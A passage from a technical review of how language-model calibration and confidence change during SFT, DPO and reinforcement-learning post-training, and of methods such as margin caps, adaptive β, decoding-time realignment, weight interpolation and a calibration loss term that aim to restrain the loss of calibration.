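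The stages also differed in length: Think's SFT used about 2.3 million examples and its DPO about 200,000 pairs. Per 100,000 examples, the model lost 2.7 percentage points of diversity in SFT and 2.0 in DPO. This calculation ignores repeated passes and differences in learning rate, but it makes the drop at SFT look much less abrupt. Diversity can also fall because a model stops giving wrong answers, so these results don't directly show how calibration changed.

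To separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data, researchers have to train the same model on the same data with different objectives. *Know When You're Wrong* did this with SFT and DPO and found a higher ECE after DPO. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of maths problems with SFT and, separately, with reinforcement learning. The comparison depended on where in the response they measured confidence. Before the reasoning began, confidence predicted which problems the model would solve with an AUROC of 0.53 after SFT and 0.32 after reinforcement learning. For finished responses, the order reversed. Taking a majority vote among only the most confident tenth of responses raised accuracy by 5.4 points after reinforcement learning and lowered it by 5.4 points after SFT. Measuring confidence at the first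 token may therefore rank training stages differently from measuring it over whole answers.

Calibration could easily be measured across the training stages of more models. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists ten public lineages with checkpoints from successive stages, including several sizes of OLMo 2. Measuring these would show whether the Tülu 3 pattern is typical, but such comparisons are observational and do not isolate the effect of one objective, as *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) notes.

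### Smooth curves within a stage

In Huang and colleagues' ten-epoch DPO run, ECE rose at every checkpoint, with no visible jump. The growth law predicts that margins eventually grow with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training should add the same amount to the margin. ECE grew faster than that. Excluding the first epoch, where the paper's tables conflict, ECE rose by about 0.040 per doubling between epochs 2 and 5, and by 0.056 between epochs 5 and 10, a single doubling. If it had kept its per-epoch rate from epochs 2 to 5, it would have risen by 0.088 over the last five epochs, so its growth was between logarithmic and linear.

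Falling accuracy explains part of the difference, since the growth law describes only margins. But it can't explain all of it, because the first-token margin also grew faster than a logarithm, by 0.28 per doubling at first and 0.39 per doubling later. The run may still have been in the transition between the linear growth the law predicts early in training and the logarithmic growth it predicts later, or the optimiser may have kept the steps large. A falling learning rate would also slow the curve, so the slowdown alone is weak evidence for the growth law.

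After the first epoch, ECE never rose by more than 0.037 between one checkpoint and the next. A larger jump could have happened only if ECE also fell between the same two checkpoints.

*Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and recorded accuracy, ECE and the average change in the logits from the original model at every epoch. Early in training, the model adapted usefully while staying close to the original. Further training changed its confidence more than it improved its accuracy, and calibration worsened as the logits moved further away. Calibration can therefore start to worsen gradually partway through a run, although a language model in preference tuning may behave differently.

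The best evidence for abrupt change comes from reinforcement learning, where entropy can collapse over a fairly small part of a run. But the researchers who recorded entropy at every step did not record ECE. From the available evidence, confidence seems to change more gradually. Average confidence rose steadily in Ma and colleagues' run, and Zhou and colleagues saw the distribution of confidence shift towards 1 as accuracy improved.

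Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code has five public checkpoints spread over 2,400 steps of GRPO on coding tasks. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* used them to test how well the model recalled information from its prompt, and accuracy fell from 59% to 51%. Measuring ECE at the same checkpoints could help show how gradually calibration changes, but nobody appears to have published those results.

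Intermediate checkpoints from SFT and DPO are harder to find, partly because standard training scripts don't keep them. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) re-ran OLMo 2's post-training and had to modify the developers' SFT and DPO scripts to save these checkpoints. The only other code change was to the name of the output folder, so saving checkpoints more often mainly requires more storage and testing.

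### The first steps of a run

According to the growth law for DPO under plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate, a pair's margin grows fastest at the start of training and never suddenly speeds up. If calibration follows the margins, much of the change could happen before the first saved checkpoint, and a smooth change would then look like a jump followed by a plateau.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* found this pattern in SFT on English–Afrikaans translation, although the confidence scores improved. The prediction–rejection ratio for average token probability rose from 0.09 before training to 0.35 after one epoch, and was only 0.37 at the end. The closest thing to a reported break is a fall of 0.29 in the same ratio between consecutive epochs, in the same study. Some of that fall could be noise, since the score's standard deviation across three training runs was about 0.1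 after one epoch of translation training.

Training can fail abruptly when the learning rate is far above what is normally used. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) deliberately raised the rate and tracked the loss. At 25 and 40 times the normal rate, the model collapsed within 25 steps. At 15 times, the loss worsened slowly enough to follow. The study did not measure calibration, but a model whose predictions collapse would probably lose its calibration too.

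### How a threshold makes smooth drift look abrupt

A count of confident errors can rise sharply even when the model changes at a constant rate. Suppose every question has two possible answers, A and B, and the margin is the logit of A minus the logit of B. Let the margins be normally distributed across questions with a standard deviation of 1. Confidence in A passes 0.95 when the margin exceeds $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. If training raises the mean margin by equal amounts, the results are:

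| Mean margin | Average confidence in A | Questions with confidence above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.97 | 85% |

Moving the mean from 1 to 2 puts another 15% of questions above the threshold, and moving it from 2 to 3 adds 35%. Average confidence rises by 0.15 in the first step and by 0.09 in the second. The change therefore appears to accelerate when measured by the number of confident answers, but to slow down when measured by average confidence. If A is wrong on the same share of questions at every margin, the number of confident errors also accelerates.

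This effect could explain why the entropy and confident-error results seem inconsistent in the Tülu 3 series. The share of all answers, right or wrong, with confidence above 0.95 was 6.8% for the base model, 14.4% after SFT, 24.1% after DPO and 28.5% at the final checkpoint. The largest increase came in DPO. But if the underlying margins were normal with a constant spread, these increases would correspond to shifts of 0.43, 0.36 and 0.13 standard deviations, with the largest in SFT, as for entropy. DPO may have produced more new confident answers because SFT had already moved many answers close to the threshold. This is only a rough consistency check, since there are four checkpoints and the real margins may not be normal.

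The choice of threshold can also change when a break appears to occur. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* places the onset of damage in one experiment at step 220 when the threshold is a loss 0.30 nats above that of a healthy run. A much tighter threshold, based on normal variation in the loss, moves the onset to step 10.

Single questions can switch answers quickly without any break in training. Consider reinforcement learning with no KL penalty on a two-answer question, where the reward favours A by δ. If training adjusts the two logits directly, the probability $p$ of A changes at the rate

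$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\delta\, p^2(1-p)^2$$

The probability $p$ of A changes slowly when it is near 0 or 1 and fastest at one half. If A starts at 1%, it takes about 3.6 times as long to reach 10% as it then takes to go from 10% to 90%. A plot of $p$ for this question would show a long plateau and then a sudden jump. Different questions usually switch at different times, so the average over a test set should change more smoothly. The average would jump only if many questions switched together, for instance because they depend on the same weights.

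### Measurements that would identify a real break

A simple way to distinguish gradual from abrupt decay is to save checkpoints more often. If calibration changes gradually, halving the number of steps between two checkpoints roughly halves the difference in calibration between them. If it changes abruptly, one of the two shorter intervals still contains nearly the whole change. Checkpoints should be closest together in the first epoch, when calibration may change fastest.

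To tell gradual decay from an abrupt break, researchers should save the confidence and correctness of every answer at each checkpoint, then plot the full distribution of confidence and try several thresholds. If calibration is drifting smoothly, the apparent break moves when the threshold changes, while a real break stays at the same step. Binned ECE can also jump when answers cross a bin edge, so a sudden rise is more convincing if smooth calibration error rises too. Researchers also need to measure accuracy to distinguish sharpening from a sudden loss of knowledge.

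Measuring drift on the test questions would help to explain an abrupt change in calibration. If calibration and drift jump at the same step, the optimiser may have made a very large update. If calibration jumps while drift grows smoothly, a change in which answers gain probability is the more likely cause. Repeating the run with other random seeds would show whether the jump in calibration comes at a similar amount of drift each time. The prompt format and answer length have to stay fixed throughout, or the series could have the same problem as Zephyr's.

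Comparing checkpoints at very short intervals also requires a large test set. In the ten-epoch run, ECE rose by only about 0.003 every 40 steps, roughly the standard error of an accuracy estimate on 22,267 questions. Testing both checkpoints on the same questions reduces the noise, because most answers will not have changed.

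## What happens to calibration when drift or margins are restrained

If drift or widening margins cause the loss of calibration, limiting them should prevent the loss and reversing them should restore calibration. Researchers have capped the DPO margin, adjusted β during training, and moved finished models partway back to their starting point. Others have trained the model's confidence directly without limiting drift. If that also improves calibration, drift can't be the whole explanation.

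### A cap on the DPO margin

The capped loss in the Mistral experiments is called Bounded Dynamic Margin DPO (BDM-DPO). Huang and colleagues designed it to stop widening a pair's margin beyond a ceiling, and to set the ceiling lower on prompts where the reference model is uncertain:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDM}} = -\log \sigma\big(\min(\beta\Delta,\; M_{\max})\big), \qquad M_{\max} = 3.8\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{H}{\ln |V|}\right)$$

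$H$ is the entropy of the reference model's output distribution for the prompt, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For each pair, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Measure $H$. Suppose it is 1.65 nats in a model with 32,768 tokens.
2. Divide by the largest possible entropy, $\ln 32{,}768 = 10.4$, which gives 0.16.
3. Compute the ceiling, $3.8 \times e^{-0.16} = 3.24$.
4. Compare βΔ with the ceiling. Below 3.24, the loss is ordinary DPO. Above it, the loss is constant, so the gradient is zero and the pair no longer changes the weights.

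The ceiling depends only weakly on uncertainty. Huang and colleagues measured first-token entropies from 0.70 to 3.63 nats in the Zephyr and Tülu 3 series, which would give ceilings from about 3.6 down to 2.8. The cap also takes effect late, since the gradient has already fallen to 8% of its initial size at βΔ = 3.24.

At β = 0.1, this ceiling allows a margin Δ of 32 nats, far more than a model needs to become nearly certain of an answer, so it can't guarantee moderate confidence. Unlike IPO, it also doesn't pull a margin back once training on other pairs has pushed it past the ceiling through shared weights.

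Over ten epochs, the cap kept factual accuracy steady and reduced confident errors, but ECE still rose and average confidence ended as high as under standard DPO. MMLU accuracy also held at 62.7% with the cap, compared with 61.8% without it. Continued pressure to widen margins on the training pairs therefore seems to cause the loss of accuracy, but it can't be the only cause of sharpening.

One possible reason is that pairs below the ceiling keep training the model. As the easy pairs reach the ceiling, the remaining gradient comes from hard pairs, including any with wrong labels. Recording the share of pairs at the ceiling in each epoch would help check this.

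The one-epoch results are harder to explain. Huang and colleagues say that margins stay below the 3.8 cap in a single epoch, so the capped and standard losses should give similar models. They do when training starts from an SFT version of Mistral, where ECE is 0.218 with the cap and 0.224 without it. But in the β sweep, the cap lowered ECE from 0.389 to 0.362 at β = 0.05. Under the growth law, βΔ after a given number of steps is smaller when β is smaller, so the cap should have had the least effect there. Something other than the cap may have differed between those runs.

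### Adjusting β during training

Chai's method, DualLoop-DPO, changes β through two feedback loops. A fast loop raises β on batches where the model is uncertain:

$$\beta = \beta_{\text{base}}\,(1 + 4\tilde{H})$$

where $\tilde{H}$ is the entropy of the batch. A slow loop adjusts the base value according to $K$, a running average of the KL divergence:

$$\beta_{\text{base}} \leftarrow \beta_{\text{base}}\, \exp\!\left(0.01 \times \frac{K - 0.04}{0.04}\right)$$

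The target for $K$ is 0.04. The base value starts at 0.1, must stay between 0.05 and 2, and doesn't change while $K$ is within 10% of the target. If drift stayed at twice the target, the base value would rise by 1% per step, or 3.3-fold over the 120 steps of training.

According to the growth law, a higher β increases drift early in training with plain gradient descent, so the slow loop could add to the drift it is supposed to correct. Adam should weaken this effect.

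Where the reference model is uncertain, BDM-DPO stops widening the margin sooner, while DualLoop-DPO's fast loop pushes harder to widen it. If the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, the extra push could raise the model's confidence without making it more accurate. In a run long enough to converge, though, a larger β would leave a narrower margin.

Chai measured neither ECE nor factual accuracy. The paper compares responses using two language-model judges, which preferred DualLoop-DPO to a fixed β in 86% of comparisons. That share fell to 80% without the fast loop and 78% without the running average. The paper reports no drift figures, so it doesn't show whether the slow loop held drift near its target. A useful follow-up would train the same model to several KL targets and measure ECE at each.

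### Changing β after training

It is possible to approximate a different β without retraining. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the closed-form optimum. Replacing β with β/λ raises its factor $e^{r/\beta}$ to the power λ. Up to a constant, this factor is the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's, so

$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\beta}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

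Both models process the same text, and the next token comes from the softmax of λ times the tuned model's logits plus (1 − λ) times the reference model's. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, and setting it to 1 gives the tuned model. Values above 1 imitate a smaller β than the one used in training.

In the earlier example, training at β = 0.1 raised confidence in answer A from 0.60 to 0.92 while accuracy stayed at 60%. Setting λ to 0.5 lowers confidence to 0.80, the optimum for β = 0.2, and setting it to 0.1 lowers confidence to 0.65, the optimum for β = 1.

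A single λ moves the model towards the reference model, whereas a temperature correction moves it towards equal probabilities. λ reverses the same fraction of the shift on every question, but it also reverses that fraction of what the model learned from the preferences. Calibration is fully restored only at λ = 0, which removes all of the tuning.

The formula is exact for one-token answers if the tuned model has reached its optimum. For longer responses it is an approximation, because the method rescales probabilities at each token instead of over whole responses. Liu and colleagues tested the approximation on summarisation by mixing a model trained at β = 0.1 with its reference model to imitate β values from 0.2 down to 0.01. The mixtures had similar win rates to models trained at those values, even at the smallest β.

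These experiments compared rewards and win rates, not calibration. But measuring ECE across values of β would take little compute with this method, which needs only the option-letter logits of two models. Liu and colleagues already mixed Zephyr's public SFT and DPO checkpoints this way, with λ from 0 to 2, to score chat quality. Measuring ECE on the same mixtures would estimate how β affects the converged model, separately from how it affects training speed. However, if Zephyr's training stopped short of the optimum, the mixtures would not correspond exactly to other values of β.

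Running two models doubles decoding time and memory. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) notes that a developer can avoid this by choosing a regularisation strength and then training a single model to match the mixture.

### Mixing the weights before and after tuning

A cheaper way to move back is to average the weights of the two models, which produces one ordinary model. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did this with base models and their instruction-tuned versions. In its simplest form, the merged model has the weights

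$$\theta_w = (1 - w)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + w\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

Their main results use a variant that moves along an arc instead of a straight line, and the straight-line version gave a similar pattern. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, include:

| Test | Tuned share $w$ | Accuracy: base | Merged | Tuned | ECE: merged | Tuned |
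|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 0.9 | 46.5% | 51.0% | 50.7% | 0.074 | 0.198 |
| GPQA | 0.7 | 31.5% | 33.0% | 29.1% | 0.065 | 0.320 |

On BBH, moving a tenth of the way back removed 63% of the tuned model's ECE. Accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, so nearly all of the improvement came from lower confidence. On GPQA, ECE fell by 25.5 points and accuracy rose by 3.9. Some of the accuracy gain may come from picking the best $w$ from several values on each benchmark, but this is unlikely to explain such large falls in ECE.

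The changes that post-training made to the weights therefore caused much of the miscalibration, and the model doesn't need all of them to answer well. For Gemma-3 12B and 27B, the best mixtures were over 4 points more accurate than the tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But moving towards the base model also undid some of what tuning was meant to teach, making the models worse at following instructions and their outputs more toxic.

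It is less clear which part of post-training was responsible, because the interpolation partly reverses preference tuning and SFT together. Hu and colleagues also don't measure drift, and moving the weights a tenth of the way back need not reverse a tenth of the change in log-odds. In the two-answer example, mixing logits at λ = 0.9 would lower confidence only from 0.92 to 0.90, a much smaller effect than the one on BBH.

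Interpolating between the SFT and DPO checkpoints of one model would isolate preference tuning. If drift on the answers determines calibration, the interpolated models should have the same ECE as models that reach the same drift through a larger β or a shorter run. If their ECE differs, how a model reaches that drift matters too.

### Adding a calibration term to DPO

Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, leave drift alone and add a term for confidence to the DPO loss. At each token of a training response, let $c$ be the probability of the model's top choice. Let $p_{\text{text}}$ be the probability of the token that actually appears in the response, and $p_{\text{other}}$ the highest probability among all other tokens. The method estimates whether the model's prediction is correct with

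$$\tilde{z} = \sigma(p_{\text{text}} - p_{\text{other}})$$

which is above one half when the top choice matches the text and below one half when it doesn't. For the preferred response, the calibration loss is the average over tokens of

$$\tilde{z}\,(1 - c) + (1 - \tilde{z})\,c$$

With $\tilde{z}$ held fixed, the derivative with respect to $c$ is $1 - 2\tilde{z}$. Training therefore raises confidence where the top choice matches the preferred text and lowers it elsewhere. For the rejected response, $\tilde{z}$ and $1 - \tilde{z}$ swap, so training lowers confidence where the top choice matches the rejected text. The full loss is the DPO loss plus a constant times the sum of the two calibration terms.

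Parikh and colleagues justify the term by proving that ECE is never larger than the average of $|c - Z|$, where $Z$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. But lowering this upper bound doesn't necessarily lower ECE. Suppose a model is right on 60% of a group of questions that it can't tell apart. Raising its confidence from 0.60 to 1 lowers the average of $|c - Z|$ from 0.48 to 0.40 but raises ECE from 0 to 0.40. On such questions, the term rewards overconfidence, as an accuracy reward does in reinforcement learning.

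The method may still help through the rejected responses. In these experiments, the model reasons before giving a label, and the label usually follows from that reasoning. If a rejected response contains reasoning that leads to a wrong label, the term teaches the model to be less confident in that label, which would help it distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Parikh and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B with five datasets, first training and testing on the same dataset, then training on MMLU and testing on the other five. Averaging over the datasets gives:

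| Test data | Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as training | SFT | 68.2% | 0.251 |
| | DPO | 70.0% | 0.250 |
| | DPO with CATTO | 70.5% | 0.212 |
| Other datasets | SFT | 28.0% | 0.258 |
| | DPO | 32.1% | 0.279 |
| | DPO with CATTO | 32.4% | 0.222 |

When training and test data matched, DPO left average ECE unchanged, while CATTO lowered ECE below the SFT model's on all five datasets. On datasets that differed from the training data, DPO raised ECE by 0.021 even though accuracy rose by 4 points, and CATTO lowered it by more than that at about the same accuracy.

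The results on other datasets should be read with some caution, because the models did worse than random guessing on some of them. After CATTO, for example, the model chose the better of two summaries only 30% of the time, which suggests that it often failed to give a valid answer. Still, the results indicate that a DPO model can become better calibrated without an added limit on drift. Parikh and colleagues did not measure drift, so the calibration term could have reduced it indirectly.

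Similarly, Xiao and colleagues greatly reduced the ECE of four overconfident, preference-tuned models by training them further on correct answer letters, without a loss term to keep them near the original reference model. The models kept most of what preference tuning had taught them. GPT-4 preferred their responses to those from before this training 46% to 62% of the time, which suggests that good responses don't require overconfidence on exam questions.

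### The claim that high accuracy rules out perfect calibration

Xiao and colleagues argue that calibration eventually conflicts with accuracy. They define a critical accuracy, $a^*$, as the highest accuracy that any model with an ECE of zero can reach. Models below $a^*$ are in the calibratable regime and could become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while models above it are in the non-calibratable regime and must have an ECE greater than zero. They also derive an upper limit on ECE of $2|a^* - a|$ for a model with accuracy $a$, but the proof shows only that some model with that accuracy meets the limit, and a badly trained model can exceed it.

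The impossibility follows from the definition, since a perfectly calibrated model above $a^*$ would raise $a^*$. It matters only if $a^*$ is below 100%. But the theorems behind the limits assume that a model can represent any probability distribution. Under that assumption, a model could give every right answer a probability of 1, so $a^*$ is 100% and no model falls in the non-calibratable regime.

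Even a model with limited knowledge can usually be calibrated without changing its answers. If it answers 90% of four-option questions correctly, it can give its chosen answer a probability of 0.90 every time and split the rest equally among the other options. Its accuracy stays at 90% and the ECE of its top answers is zero. Any real conflict between accuracy and calibration must therefore come from the limits of a particular network and training method, and Xiao and colleagues say that $a^*$ depends on both.

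Their experiments show a conflict for one method. They trained the models on the text of exam questions as well as the answers, and added a penalty on calibration error with a varying weight:

| Model | No penalty: accuracy / ECE | Weight 1 | Weight 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 89.6% / 0.088 | 83.4% / 0.090 | 43.7% / 0.018 |
| Vicuna-7B | 83.2% / 0.122 | 60.2% / 0.047 | 38.8% / 0.105 |
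| Olmo 2-7B | 88.5% / 0.100 | 85.1% / 0.099 | 49.0% / 0.004 |
| Mistral-7B | 90.9% / 0.098 | 83.0% / 0.098 | 42.2% / 0.037 |

For every model except Vicuna, a weight of 1 lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points and hardly changed ECE. ECE fell substantially only at a weight of 1.8, when accuracy dropped below 50%. This looks more like a weakness of the penalty than a general trade-off between calibration and accuracy. In *Know When You're Wrong*, SFT on correct answers improved both ECE and accuracy.

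The claim has little bearing on longer DPO training, at least where that training lowers accuracy. In the ten-epoch Mistral run, accuracy on factual questions fell while ECE rose, so the model moved further into the calibratable regime. By this account, its overconfidence could be removed without losing more accuracy, but recalibration alone would not recover the facts it had lost.

A critical accuracy could matter more for training that raises accuracy, such as RLVR or SFT on correct answers. But heavier training can also harm calibration when accuracy stays the same. On ARC-Challenge, which neither version used for training, Xiao and colleagues' models trained on whole questions with a penalty weight of 1 had accuracies within 1.4 points of those trained only on answer letters. The whole-question models had higher ECE in all four cases, at 0.067 to 0.081 compared with 0.023 to 0.069. A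 critical accuracy can't explain that difference. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training length, because the two versions used different losses, but it does show that a gain on the training datasets can come with worse calibration elsewhere.
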